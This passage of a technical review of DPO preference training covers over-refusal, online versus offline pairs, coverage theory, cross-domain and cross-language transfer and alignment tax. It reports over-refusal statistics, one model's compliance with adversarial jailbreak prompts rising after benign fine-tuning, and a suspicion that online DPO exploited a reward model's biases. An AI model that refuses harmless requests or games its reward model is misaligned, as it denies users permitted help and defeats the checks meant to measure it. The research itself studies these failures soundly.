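| R1-Distill-8B, STAR-1 | 17.6% | 12.0% |
| R1-Distill-8B, self-generated | 21.2% | 1.6% |

Self-generated data caused less over-refusal on both models, but on R1-Distill-8B the larger model's data prevented more harmful answers. The classifier that filtered the self-generated data was from the same family as the one that judged the harmful answers, which may bias the results in the method's favour. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) likewise found that, in models that reason about images and text, safety data from outside teachers reduced attack success but raised over-refusal.

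The instruction to refuse was essential. When Lee and colleagues sampled answers without it, they kept only prompts for which all five answers were safe. Training on these left Qwen3-8B no safer than before, because a model learns little from its own answer to a prompt it already handles well.

### Over-refusal and the choice of prompts

DPO can make a model refuse more harmless prompts even when it improves safety only slightly. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO raised the share of safe responses to StrongREJECT prompts from 94.0% to 94.9%, while accuracy on an over-refusal test fell from 91.8% to 80.7%. Guan and colleagues found that the effect varied by model. The refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts rose from 47.6% to 69.2% for the smaller Qwen model but fell slightly for Llama-3.1, from 10.8% to 8.8%.

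Harmless prompts in the training data help prevent over-refusal. When Menezes and colleagues raised the share of general data in their SFT mixture from 10% to 50%, over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9%, though on only 34 test prompts. The choice of harmless prompts matters too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to cues that models pick up from harmful training prompts. In its SFT experiments, 248 harmless examples built around the same cues gave a better balance of safety and over-refusal than about 22,000 general ones.

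The wording of the responses can also act as a cue. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates a refusal into its opening statement and the reasons that follow and finds that the formulaic opening contributes significantly to false refusals.

### Why familiar prompts are a weak test

If nearly every harmful training prompt asks openly for something dangerous, a model could learn to refuse requests that have a harmful purpose or requests that contain certain words. Either rule would score almost perfectly on held-out prompts of the same kind. But the word-based rule would miss harmful requests phrased in innocent language and refuse harmless ones that contain those words, such as a nurse's. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) argues that reasoning models tend to learn such rules first during safety training. Wording and format are easier to learn than intent, and once the model can predict the right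 answer from them, there is little training error left to make it learn anything else.

Guan and colleagues fine-tuned their DPO-trained models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with no safety content. The larger Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, then complied with only 1.0% of direct harmful requests, but its compliance with one kind of adversarial prompt rose from 6.7% before the fine-tuning to 86.9%. A developer who tested only direct requests would have missed this increase.

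A good score on one set of adversarial prompts also doesn't show that a model will refuse others. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models trained with the same recipe fail on different prompts. Xu and colleagues measured their 99.9% on SafeRLHF, the dataset that supplied the training prompts. Wang and colleagues used a separate benchmark, but the AdvBench request they print as an example is direct. Of the DPO experiments here, Guan and colleagues' gives the best evidence that refusals can extend to unfamiliar prompts, and it used preference pairs written by other models.

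## Experiments that collect new pairs during training

Fixed preference pairs go out of date as training changes the model. Iterative and online DPO replace them with new pairs from the current model, in a loop of four steps:

1. Draw a prompt from a fixed list, such as the student's question about the late assignment.
2. Sample two or more replies from the current model.
3. Have a labeller compare the replies. If there are more than two, the highest- and lowest-scoring ones usually form the pair.
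4. Update the model with the DPO loss on the new pair, then go back to step 1.

Online DPO completes this loop at every training step, and iterative DPO completes it once per round. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) describes a version in which developers first fit a preference model to existing pairs to serve as the labeller, and typically use a different part of the prompt list in each round.

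Collecting new pairs during training can correct bad replies that the original pairs don't cover. Suppose DPO has made the model more likely to suggest inventing a family emergency as an excuse, a reply that appears in none of the original pairs. If the pairs are fixed, the loss doesn't directly penalize that reply. If new pairs are collected from the model's own samples, the reply starts to appear in them, the labeller can mark it as worse, and the next update makes it less likely. This works only for replies that the model gives often enough to be sampled.

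Collecting new pairs during training doesn't fill gaps in the prompts, because every round draws on the same list. If the list contains only forum posts, no round will produce a pair about a nurse's handover notes. The labeller's mistakes also remain, and repetition can make them worse. A labeller that overrates long answers will favour the longer reply in every round, and each round samples from a model that already writes longer answers than it did before.

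When a model trained on the original pairs labels the new ones, the new pairs add no information about what people prefer. Any gain has to come from making better use of the original judgements, perhaps by applying them to the current responses of the model being trained or by turning them into labels that are easier to learn from.

### The same pairs in a different order

Tang and colleagues tested five possible explanations for the online advantage. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model, as a stand-in for human judges, to relabel every pair in four datasets (Reddit summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and chatbot comparisons). The offline policies trained directly on those labels. For the online runs, a smaller preference model trained on the same labels and then labelled fresh samples, so both methods relied on the same original judgements. Most of the policies had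 770 million parameters. The researchers used the IPO loss instead of DPO's, but they expect similar results for DPO.

Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The gap was larger for summaries and helpful dialogue than for the other two datasets. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, which if anything favoured offline training. But they tested only on training prompts, so the results don't show how the two methods compare on unfamiliar prompts.

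The first explanation they tested was coverage, meaning which responses the data contain. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them as an ordinary offline dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. The policy trained on shuffled pairs did little better than one trained on the original offline data, except on the chatbot comparisons, where it came close to the online result. Performance held up under light shuffling but fell markedly under heavy shuffling.

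The comparison between the online run and the shuffled dataset is the cleanest evidence that fresh sampling itself matters. Both used the same prompts, responses and labels, so neither extra label information nor a better labeller can explain the difference in results. They differed in whether the model saw each pair at a time when it was likely to write those responses.

### Good responses from the wrong model

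Tang and colleagues next tested the effect of data quality. They sampled both responses in each pair from the final online policy, which wrote much better than the starting model, and had the large preference model label each pair. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly.

They find this result hard to reconcile with theory, which they read as predicting that training will produce a better policy than the one that generated the data. The formula from *What Matters in Data for DPO?* makes the result less surprising. DPO rewards whatever distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones. If the same strong policy generated both, the features that make it strong appear in both responses and mostly cancel, so the starting model is left to learn the finer distinctions between two good answers.

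That doesn't explain the result of a second test, which paired responses from the final online policy with responses from an earlier, weaker version of it. These pairs had more contrast but were no more helpful. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the starting model, or from the original dataset, which SFT had already taught the model to imitate. Such pairs resemble the first batch of an online run.

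### Better at ranking, worse at writing

Offline policies rank responses less accurately than the preference model that guides online training, and this was a third possible explanation. But policies that ranked responses more accurately did not generally write better ones. On the original pairs, offline policies ranked the two responses correctly 60% to 70% of the time and online policies slightly less than 50%, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, accuracy and win rate had little correlation.

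The better ranking came with likelihood displacement. The chosen responses in the original data lost probability in every kind of run, and most in the offline runs. Nothing in online training keeps a policy ranking old pairs correctly, since its training pairs keep changing. The online policies did not rank even their own samples better than chance, which Tang and colleagues take as a sign that all the policies in their study were far from optimal.

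### Imitation and model size

The fourth test used ordinary SFT on only the better response in each pair, instead of a loss that contrasts the two. Online training still beat offline training on most of the tasks, though not on the chatbot comparisons. But this time, training on the shuffled online pairs worked about as well as the online run.

So the timing of the pairs mattered for a loss that makes rejected responses less likely, but hardly mattered for one that only trains the model to imitate responses. The squeezing effect is a plausible explanation, but nobody measured it in these runs. The effect is worse when the rejected response is already improbable, and a shuffled dataset contains many responses that the current model would almost never write, because later versions of the model wrote them.

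The final experiments used policies with up to 11 billion parameters. On two of the three tasks, larger models nearly closed the gap between online training and training on the shuffled online pairs. The gap between online training and training on the original offline pairs shrank much more slowly. Larger models may therefore tolerate stale pairs better but still need the responses that online sampling supplies. The largest of these models is small by current standards, and the trend could continue or level off in larger ones.

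### When good responses are improbable

Tajwar and colleagues studied when fresh, on-policy sampling helps, using simple bandit problems (in which the learner picks from a set of options and sees a reward), synthetic language tasks, and full-scale experiments built from AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. They found that it depends largely on how often the reference model already gives the best responses. If it rarely does, on-policy sampling generally helps. If it often does, offline training can work well, and even imitating good responses may be enough.

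Suppose, for illustration, that the best kind of reply has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the reference model. Only about two of every 1,000 pairs sampled from that model will contain such a reply. If training on these and other slightly better replies raises the probability to 1 in 50, about 40 of the next 1,000 pairs will contain one. If the probability then reaches 1 in 4, about 440 will. An offline dataset from the reference model would still have only about two such pairs per thousand, however long training continued.

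Lowering the probability of bad responses helped in the same situations, and its benefits added to those of fresh sampling. Tajwar and colleagues explain both benefits by distinguishing two ways of matching a target distribution. Imitation is "mode-covering", meaning that it favours giving some probability to every good response, and it moves probability slowly as a result. On-policy reinforcement learning and some contrastive losses are "mode-seeking", meaning that they can put most of the probability on a few good responses and neglect the rest. This is faster, though it presumably makes responses less varied.

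The finding seems to conflict with *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, where Phi-2, a weak model that seldom wrote good answers, got worse after a first round of training on its own responses. But that experiment compared fresh samples with a different alternative. Phi-2's off-policy pairs came from other, often stronger models and included answers it could hardly have found by sampling. Repeated sampling and training can lead to an improbable response only if the model produces slightly better responses along the way and the labeller recognizes them. Fresh sampling is therefore most useful when good responses are rare but the model can still reach them through such steps.

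### Coverage that improves during training

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves a theorem about this increase. When new pairs are collected during training, each update changes the model that generates the next batch, so coverage can change too, whereas most theory treats it as a fixed property of the data. If an update brings the model closer to the target policy, its samples cover the target's responses better, and the next batch is more informative.

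The proof describes each response by a list of numerical features. A policy is the reference model reweighted by a weighted sum of those features, so learning means finding the target's weights. Let $r_k$ be a bound on the distance between the model's weights and the target's after $k$ rounds, and let $n$ be the number of comparisons per round. Leaving out the details of the constants,

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{a}{n}\,C(r_k)$$

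where $a$ is a constant for the problem and $C(r)$ measures the worst coverage of any policy within distance $r$ of the target. $C(r)$ is large when some feature varies a lot among the target's responses but hardly at all among the model's own, since the samples then contain few comparisons that reveal the feature's weight. It falls to 1 when the model reaches the target.

For example, suppose the starting distance is 3, $a/n$ is 0.005, and coverage follows the paper's general upper bound, $C(r) = e^{2r}$. The distance falls from 3 to about 1.42, 0.29, 0.09 and 0.08 over four rounds. An offline learner that collected all four batches from the starting model would reach about 0.71, because $C(3)$, about 400, would apply to all of them. It would need more than 300 batches to reach 0.08.

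Both learners need more comparisons when the starting model has poor coverage. If $\varepsilon$ is the final error a developer will accept, the offline learner needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case, where $C$ is the coverage constant at the starting distance $R$. On-policy DPO needs about $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$, or $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ if that is larger. Its advantage is therefore greatest when the developer wants a small error. The theorem gives no guarantee if the first batch is too small to bring the model any closer to the target.

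The theorem's other assumptions are demanding. The features must be able to express the target exactly, every update must reach the minimum of the loss, coverage must not change too erratically with distance, and new judgements must follow the true preferences under the Bradley–Terry model. If the labeller is biased, the same argument would give fast convergence to the labeller's preferences. The theorem also assumes that prompts come from one fixed distribution throughout.

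A second result weakens the case for relying on fresh samples alone. Two rounds are enough, whatever the starting model's coverage, if half of each batch comes from the current model and the other half from a fixed set of responses designed to cover the features evenly. Developers could choose that fixed set before training, but only if they knew the relevant features, and nobody knows these for a language model.

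The theorem also assumes that the original reference model is kept throughout training. If a developer instead resets the reference to the latest model each round and reuses the same reward, the ideal policy after $K$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{Kr/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original reference and $r$ is now the reward. As $K$ grows, this policy approaches one that always gives the highest-scoring response. This is an argument against updating the reference model, which some versions of iterative DPO do.

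### Fresh pairs and more labels

The paper's experimental results agree with the theorem, but they don't isolate the effect of coverage. In the first experiment, a Pythia model trained on summarizing Reddit posts for five rounds of on-policy DPO, with a larger reward model labelling the pairs. An off-policy model trained for five epochs on the pairs from the first round. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy model's win rate rose well above the off-policy model's, which stopped improving early and then declined.

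The on-policy model was therefore trained on five times as many different labelled pairs. Some of its advantage could come from that extra data rather than from the source of the responses. A fairer comparison would sample five pairs per post from the starting model, label them all, and train on each once.

The second experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with a different reward model. It compared DPO with preference distillation, which uses the reward model's probability that each response wins rather than a record of which one won. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

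| Training | DPO | Preference distillation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| Off-policy, three epochs | 41.3 | 36.5 |
| On-policy, round 1 | 39.8 | 37.9 |
| On-policy, round 2 | 43.2 | 41.4 |
| On-policy, round 3 | 45.4 | 44.0 |

Off-policy DPO achieved about two thirds of the improvement of three rounds of on-policy DPO. On-policy DPO's lead was also largely confined to chat. Off-policy DPO scored higher on TruthfulQA (57.2 against 55.5) and on a set of science questions (65.6 against 64.5), while the on-policy model led by less than a point on GSM8K.

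### What an explicit preference model adds

The labeller may account for part of the online advantage even without fresh samples. Zhang and colleagues ran offline and iterative DPO on HH-RLHF with two Pythia models, using a reward model based on Mistral-7B in place of human judges. For the iterative version, they first trained an explicit preference model on the offline pairs. This model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy and differed only by an extra layer that outputs a score.

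Iterative DPO won more often at both model sizes. The explicit reward model also estimated preference probabilities and ranked newly generated responses more accurately than the offline DPO policy's implicit reward. These results fit Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis that judging responses is easier to learn than writing them.

If the explicit preference model is the important part, a developer should be able to use it without sampling anything new. Zhang and colleagues' method, DP3O, does this by training an explicit preference model on the offline pairs and then running an offline loss on the same pairs, with the preference model's probabilities mixed into the labels.

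Suppose the explicit model gives the polite reply a 70% chance of beating the rude one. An ordinary DPO label records only that the polite reply won, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. With 0.7 as the label, the loss is

$$-0.7\log\sigma(m) - 0.3\log\sigma(-m)$$

where $m$ is the margin between the implicit rewards. This is lowest at a margin of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, and rises again beyond it. The softer label conveys how close the contest was, which one recorded judgement can't do. It also gives the model no reason to keep suppressing the rejected response. Either effect could improve the result.

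On chat benchmarks, DP3O performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time, so fresh sampling isn't always necessary for gains of that size. But this finding may not generalize. In the off-policy results for Llama in the table above, distillation alone did worse than ordinary DPO on fixed pairs, and fresh pairs then added 7.5 points.

For distillation, DP3O learns its preference model from the offline data and mixes that model's probabilities with the original labels, whereas the Llama experiment used an outside reward model and sharpened its probabilities by a large factor. A separate preference model had labelled all of Tang and colleagues' shuffled pairs, and most of the gap remained. Those labels recorded only the winner, however, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from probabilities. The explicit model probably explains some of the online advantage,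 but the share seems to vary a good deal with the setup.

### A labeller that fails on fresh text

A labeller that works well on a fixed dataset can work badly when it labels new pairs during training. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained tiny models, with 125 million or 500 million parameters, on 30% of the human labels in a dataset and used them to label the rest. They then trained a larger model on those new labels with DPO, giving more weight to the pairs where the labeller was confident.

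On HH-RLHF, the 125-million-parameter labeller's choices matched the human labels only 64% of the time, but the confidence-weighted method did better on average than DPO with all the human labels. With this method, a small OPT model's responses scored higher than the SFT model's on a separate reward model 68.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% for DPO with human labels. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 70.6% and 65.1%.

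Afzali and colleagues then used the tiny labeller in online DPO to label fresh responses from the larger model. Performance was substantially worse than with a dedicated reward model. They attribute this to the larger model's responses becoming less and less like the original pairs the labeller was trained on.

Both online runs used fresh samples, so the difference between them comes from the labeller. The change in the text may not fully explain that difference, because the dedicated reward model could be the better judge on any pair. Tang and colleagues have more direct evidence that the change in text matters. In their online runs, the preference model agreed less and less with the stand-in for human judges as the policy moved away from the original data. They think this partly explains why the quality of the online policies eventually declined.

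A new response is useful because the old data contain little information about it, but for the same reason, a labeller trained on the old data has little relevant training for judging it. Collecting more rounds of pairs doesn't help unless the developer also updates the labeller or uses one trained on much broader data.

### Danish benchmarks and programming contests

Online training does not always have an advantage, even with a strong reward model. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, on its own responses. For each prompt, they sampled 64 responses and scored them with a reward model trained on English preferences. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one. For the rejected one, they used the response closest to two standard deviations below the average score, which is poor but usually not the worst.

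On seven Danish tests, offline DPO with these pairs raised the average score by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and kept it there. Online DPO with the same reward model stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score and fluctuated more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the online model learned to exploit the reward model's biases, whereas offline training used the reward model only once, before the policy had changed.

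The offline pairs in this experiment were also the model's own, so the result is weak evidence against refreshing the data and no evidence against using self-written data. To save computation, the online version sampled 16 responses per prompt instead of 64. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 64 lies about 2.3 standard deviations above the average and the best of 16 about 1.8, so the online model probably had worse examples to learn from. The researchers call the result suggestive, since it covers one language and one online method. They did not test directly whether the model exploited the reward model.

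They also tested whether it matters which model wrote the pairs, and the results were similarly close. They repeated the offline training of EuroLLM-9B with pairs written by aya-3B, a smaller model. When they trained on all seven languages together, the average gain was 0.4 points with EuroLLM-9B's own pairs and 0.2 with aya-3B's. For Danish, aya-3B's pairs gave the larger gain, 1.7 points compared with 1.1.

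Xu, Fu and colleagues used iterative DPO to train a model on its own CodeContests programs, which left it far below its SFT score. Test cases judged the programs, so the labeller is a less likely cause here. PPO also trained the model on its own programs but raised that score, so learning from its own output was not the problem. The DPO loss may handle pairs of similar programs badly, or the training may have refreshed the pairs too rarely.

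## Tests on prompts from other domains

Online DPO uses new responses during training but keeps the same prompts. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) ran the fullest test of how preference training carries over to new kinds of prompt, in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained models on preferences from a source domain and tested them on both that domain and a second, target domain.

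The researchers trained summarization models on Reddit posts and tested them on CNN and Daily Mail news articles. They trained advice models on an engineering forum and tested them on questions from a cooking forum. They trained safety models on requests about cybercrime and tested them on requests about violence and physical harm. All the models started as pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-3-7B. The researchers compared SFT, DPO, PPO, GRPO and two other preference methods, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad, while ORPO adds a preference term to SFT and needs no reference model.

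For summaries and advice, GPT-5-nano compared each response with a reference response from the dataset. On the advice questions, it agreed with individual human annotators 62% to 80% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

### The generalization gap

Karouzos and colleagues define the generalization gap as the win rate in the source domain minus the win rate in the target domain. The table shows Llama's win rates after training on Reddit data only.

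| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from gaps like these that offline methods specialize too much in the source domain. DPO did specialize, since it raised the SFT model's score by 30 points on Reddit and 22 on news. But its news score was within a point of GRPO's, so the two models would have been about equally good for someone who only needed news summaries.

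The gap is a poor measure of transfer because a method can shrink it by doing badly in the source domain. PPO has the smallest gap in the table partly because it made the SFT model worse at summarizing Reddit posts. The gap also depends on how good the reference summaries are in each domain. Llama had a gap of 29 points before any training, and DPO then raised both scores by similar amounts, 45 points on Reddit and 42 on news.

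OLMo's results show the same problem. The pretrained model had a gap of 2.6 points and won 39.1% of comparisons on news. SFT on both domains followed by DPO on Reddit pairs widened the gap to 20.9 points but also raised the win rate on news to 66.9%.

The SFT stage had a large effect on transfer. When the researchers applied DPO directly to the pretrained Llama, its win rate was still 85.2% on Reddit but only 38.3% on news. When they included news articles and their reference summaries in the SFT data, then ran DPO on the Reddit pairs, the win rates were 87.7% on Reddit and 68.5% on news. A developer with no preference judgements from a new domain can therefore improve a model there by adding examples from that domain to the SFT data.

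The comparison between methods is less certain, because the learning rate for DPO was ten times that for PPO and GRPO. Each testbed covers only one direction of transfer. Other DPO experiments have shown harm outside the training domain. For example, some Baichuan2 models scored lower on SuperCLUE-Math after training on MATH.

### Synthetic pairs for the new domain

Karouzos and colleagues also built preference pairs for the target domain without collecting new human judgements. A larger teacher model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, generated up to three responses to each target prompt. They paired each of these, as the chosen response, with the dataset's original response as the rejected one. To separate the effect of the prompts from that of the teacher, they made a second set in the same way from Reddit posts. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on each set, first with SFT and then with DPO.

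| Training data | Reddit, SFT | News, SFT | Reddit, DPO | News, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Reddit data | 59.57 | 36.07 | 89.87 | 58.09 |
| Teacher's summaries of Reddit posts | 72.41 | 44.15 | 90.52 | 62.88 |
| Teacher's summaries of news articles | 95.70 | 83.37 | 95.79 | 78.50 |

With DPO, switching to the teacher's summaries of Reddit posts added 4.8 points on news. Switching from Reddit posts to news articles, with the same teacher, added another 15.6. The choice of prompts mattered more than who wrote the responses in this experiment, but all the pairs were off-policy, so it didn't test responses written by Llama-3.1-8B itself. A model can therefore improve greatly in a new domain without learning from its own responses.

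The amount of data mattered little. The DPO model trained on a tenth of the news pairs still had a 77.1% win rate on news. SFT, KTO and ORPO did slightly better with the smaller set than with the full one.

Training on news also gave better results on Reddit than training on Reddit did, by 5 points with DPO and 23 with SFT, so familiarity with news can't explain all of the improvement. The length of the news prompts may also have helped, since they averaged 760 tokens and the Reddit prompts 310.

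The improvement came from SFT on the teacher's news summaries, which had already reached 83.4% before DPO lowered the score by 5 points. The test favoured imitating the teacher because it compared the model's summaries with the same kind of reference summary that served as the rejected response in training. GPT-5-nano preferred the teacher's summary in 96.5% of 200 news pairs, so a model that closely copied the teacher would win nearly every comparison.

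### Loss of variety

The models trained on synthetic pairs wrote much more uniform text. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 news articles and measured how much the summaries of each article differed in meaning, where 0 means identical. The score was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit data, 0.24 after DPO on Reddit pairs, and 0.07 after DPO on the synthetic news pairs. After GRPO on the same synthetic data, it was 0.25.

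The models used the same template for unrelated articles as well as for summaries of the same article, where some uniformity is reasonable. Their summaries of pieces about food trends, a Greek island and football technology all began "The article discusses" and went on to report what the author advised or described. This pattern appeared in about 10% of the models' summaries, compared with 10.5% of the teacher's and 0.2% of human-written ones. The judge didn't penalize it, because each summary was fluent when read on its own.

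### Cooking questions and a stricter judge

On the advice questions, moving from engineering to cooking seemed to do almost no harm. After SFT and DPO on the engineering forum, Llama won 61.5% of comparisons on cooking questions, compared with 61.4% for the pretrained model. However, some of its answers read as though an engineer had written them. When one person asked whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey add flavour, the model mostly explained how they soak up fat and prevent smoke and oven fires.

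Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a judge told to prefer a professional cook's manner and to penalize engineering jargon. The engineering-trained DPO model fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while the one trained on synthetic cooking pairs rose from 75.5% to 79.0%. They conclude that the ordinary judge had missed a real mismatch. The evidence for this is modest, because the new instructions described the fault the researchers were testing for. A model that had SFT on cooking answers before DPO on engineering pairs also lost about 3 points, though it should have sounded more like a cook.

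### From cybercrime to violence

For safety, the researchers measured the percentage of responses that OpenAI's moderation tool didn't flag as unsafe. Training on preference data about cybercrime raised Llama's score on requests about violence, but the gain varied by method. The pretrained model scored 32.9%. GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime pairs reached only 39.5%, while KTO without SFT reached 70.5%. When training used the teacher's responses to requests about violence, every method except PPO exceeded 95%.

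OLMo's results also varied by method. When trained on cybercrime data without SFT, it scored 76.5% on violence with KTO and 58.1% with DPO, up from 48.2%. SFT on the teacher's responses to requests about violence raised the score to 95.6%, but adding DPO on the synthetic pairs lowered it to 63.1%, while adding KTO or ORPO kept it above 95%.

The drop may have occurred because the synthetic pairs always counted the teacher's response as better, without any check that the original response was unsafe. Some pairs may therefore have contained two safe responses, and Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs of refusals can make a model refuse less. This doesn't explain why Llama didn't show the same drop, and nobody measured which responses became more likely after training. The moderation tool also can't detect over-refusal.

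### Transfer across languages

A prompt can have the same meaning in another language as in English, so testing in other languages helps show whether DPO changes more than the wording in its data. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained several multilingual models on 24,576 English pairs. In each pair, the chosen response was a non-toxic continuation of a text and the rejected response was a toxic one. They sampled 25 short continuations of each test prompt in 17 languages and recorded how often at least one of the 25 was toxic.

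The rate fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. It fell from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 56.8% to 23.2% for Aya-23 8B. Li and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters in the two larger models, and they think this is why those models improved less.

Researchers traced the transfer from English to other languages to individual neurons in mGPT that respond to toxic prompts in many languages and make toxic words in many languages more likely. Training on English pairs reduced these neurons' activity for prompts in other languages too. The neurons are an example of the shared features that coverage theory relies on.

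Transfer was weakest for Hindi, Korean and Czech. Toxicity fell more in languages where the model was better at matching sentences with their English translations. *Breaking mBad!* (2025), which used SFT instead of DPO, found that detoxification worked better between languages with similar scripts and for languages with a larger share of the pretraining data. DPO also made all of Li and colleagues' models less fluent, and the larger ones used less varied wording.

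In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested a different task, refusing harmful requests, in 12 European languages. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 in which other developers had disabled the internal signal for refusal, then ran DPO on pairs that ranked a refusal above a harmful answer. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that still got a harmful answer, averaged over six languages with plenty of training text and six with less.

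| Languages in the pairs | Number of pairs | 8B, more text | 8B, less text | 70B, more text | 70B, less text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six with more text | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Training on English pairs alone prevented most harmful answers in every group of languages, but Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that it is insufficient. Results from the 70B model support that conclusion. After English training, the model still answered 19.8% of the Slovenian requests harmfully, compared with 1.5% after training on all twelve languages. Results from the 8B model contradict the conclusion, because training on all twelve languages left that model less safe in the second group than training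 on English alone.

The comparison also changes the amount of data, since the balanced set has twelve times as many pairs as the English set. In separate runs that trained the 8B model on one language at a time, training on English gave the lowest rates of harmful answers across languages, while training on Latvian and Lithuanian gave the highest. A language's share of the pretraining data may therefore affect how well training in that language transfers to others, as well as how much the language gains from training in another.

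Krasnodębska and colleagues generated the rejected responses with the same 70B model they then trained, so the responses were on-policy for that model and off-policy for the 8B one. Training in English still transferred less well to other languages in the 70B model than in the 8B model. This result doesn't suggest that on-policy rejected responses help across languages, though the models also differ in size. Both models could also refuse requests before developers disabled the refusal signal, and restoring that behaviour may be easier than teaching it for the first time.

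Safety tests in English alone can miss harmful behaviour in other languages. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested open models on 200 harmful English requests and on translations of them into 60 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct gave no harmful answers in English but gave them to 13.7% of the translated requests. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct did worse in English, giving harmful answers to 13.0% of the English requests and 5.3% of the translated ones. These models went through several kinds of training, so the differences can't be attributed to DPO. When a language has no preference pairs, a method called MPO can be used instead of DPO. It compares the rewards of safe and unsafe outputs across languages, and *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes it as consistently better than DPO on cross-lingual safety benchmarks.

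### Loss of unrelated abilities

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for abilities that a model loses during preference training. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) measured this loss in eight training runs of Qwen3.5-4B, and fixed the analysis plan before six of them. The training used 549 pairs about company filings. In 378 of them, the preferred response was a detailed analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected response was a shorter version without its numbers and dates. In the other 171, the preferred response was a correct call to a software tool, and the rejected response was a call to the wrong tool. The table shows accuracy on three tasks with 160 questions each.

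| Task | Training pairs on the task | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three facts from a filing | 0 | 97.5 | 97.0 |
| Write a tool call | 171 | 98.8 | 95.2 |
| Sort a question into one of five categories | 0 | 93.8 | 63.6 |

Before DPO, the model had learned the sorting task through SFT. Halfway through DPO, it often invented categories, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". Later it invented fewer, but it increasingly chose the wrong one of the five valid categories. Final accuracy ranged from 49% to 77% across runs.

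The loss included an SFT term, which kept the chosen responses about as likely as before training. More than 96% of the growth in the margin came from making the rejected responses less likely. A fall in the probability of the chosen responses therefore can't explain the damage. But Yuan didn't test training without the SFT term or with SFT alone, so either part of the loss could have caused it.

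The pairs contained no extraction examples, yet the model kept that ability, so missing coverage is also not a complete explanation. Yuan suggests that sorting suffered most because a one-label answer is least like the long analyses that training favoured. Extraction may also have benefited from familiar material, since at least half of its questions were about the same company and section as a filing used for the pairs. Three tasks are too few to separate these explanations.

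The scoring method made a large difference too. At one point during training, extraction accuracy was 62% when scored by exact match, but 99% when "1" was accepted as equivalent to "Item 1".

### Distributionally robust DPO

Instead of collecting data from every domain, a developer can try to prepare a model for domains that differ from the data. Distributionally robust DPO does this by minimizing the loss on the worst dataset within a set distance of the real one:

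$$\min_\theta\;\max_{P:\,D(P,\,\hat P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell_{\text{DPO}}(\theta;z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a preference pair with its prompt, $\hat P$ is the distribution of the training data, and $D$ measures the distance between two distributions. The radius $\rho$ is the largest shift the developer wants to allow for. When $\rho = 0$, the formula reduces to ordinary DPO.

The choice of $D$ determines which shifts are included. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) develops one version with the KL divergence and one with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples have to move to turn one distribution into another. The KL version reweights existing examples, whereas the Wasserstein version can also move them (*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*,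 2026).

KL DPO gives each pair a weight proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is the pair's loss and $\tau$ is a setting. With $\tau$ at 0.1, a pair whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's counts 2.7 times as much. This can help if nurses' questions are rare in the data and common in use, but not if the data contain none, because reweighting doesn't add prompts. KL DPO also gives extra weight to mislabelled pairs, which tend to have a high loss.

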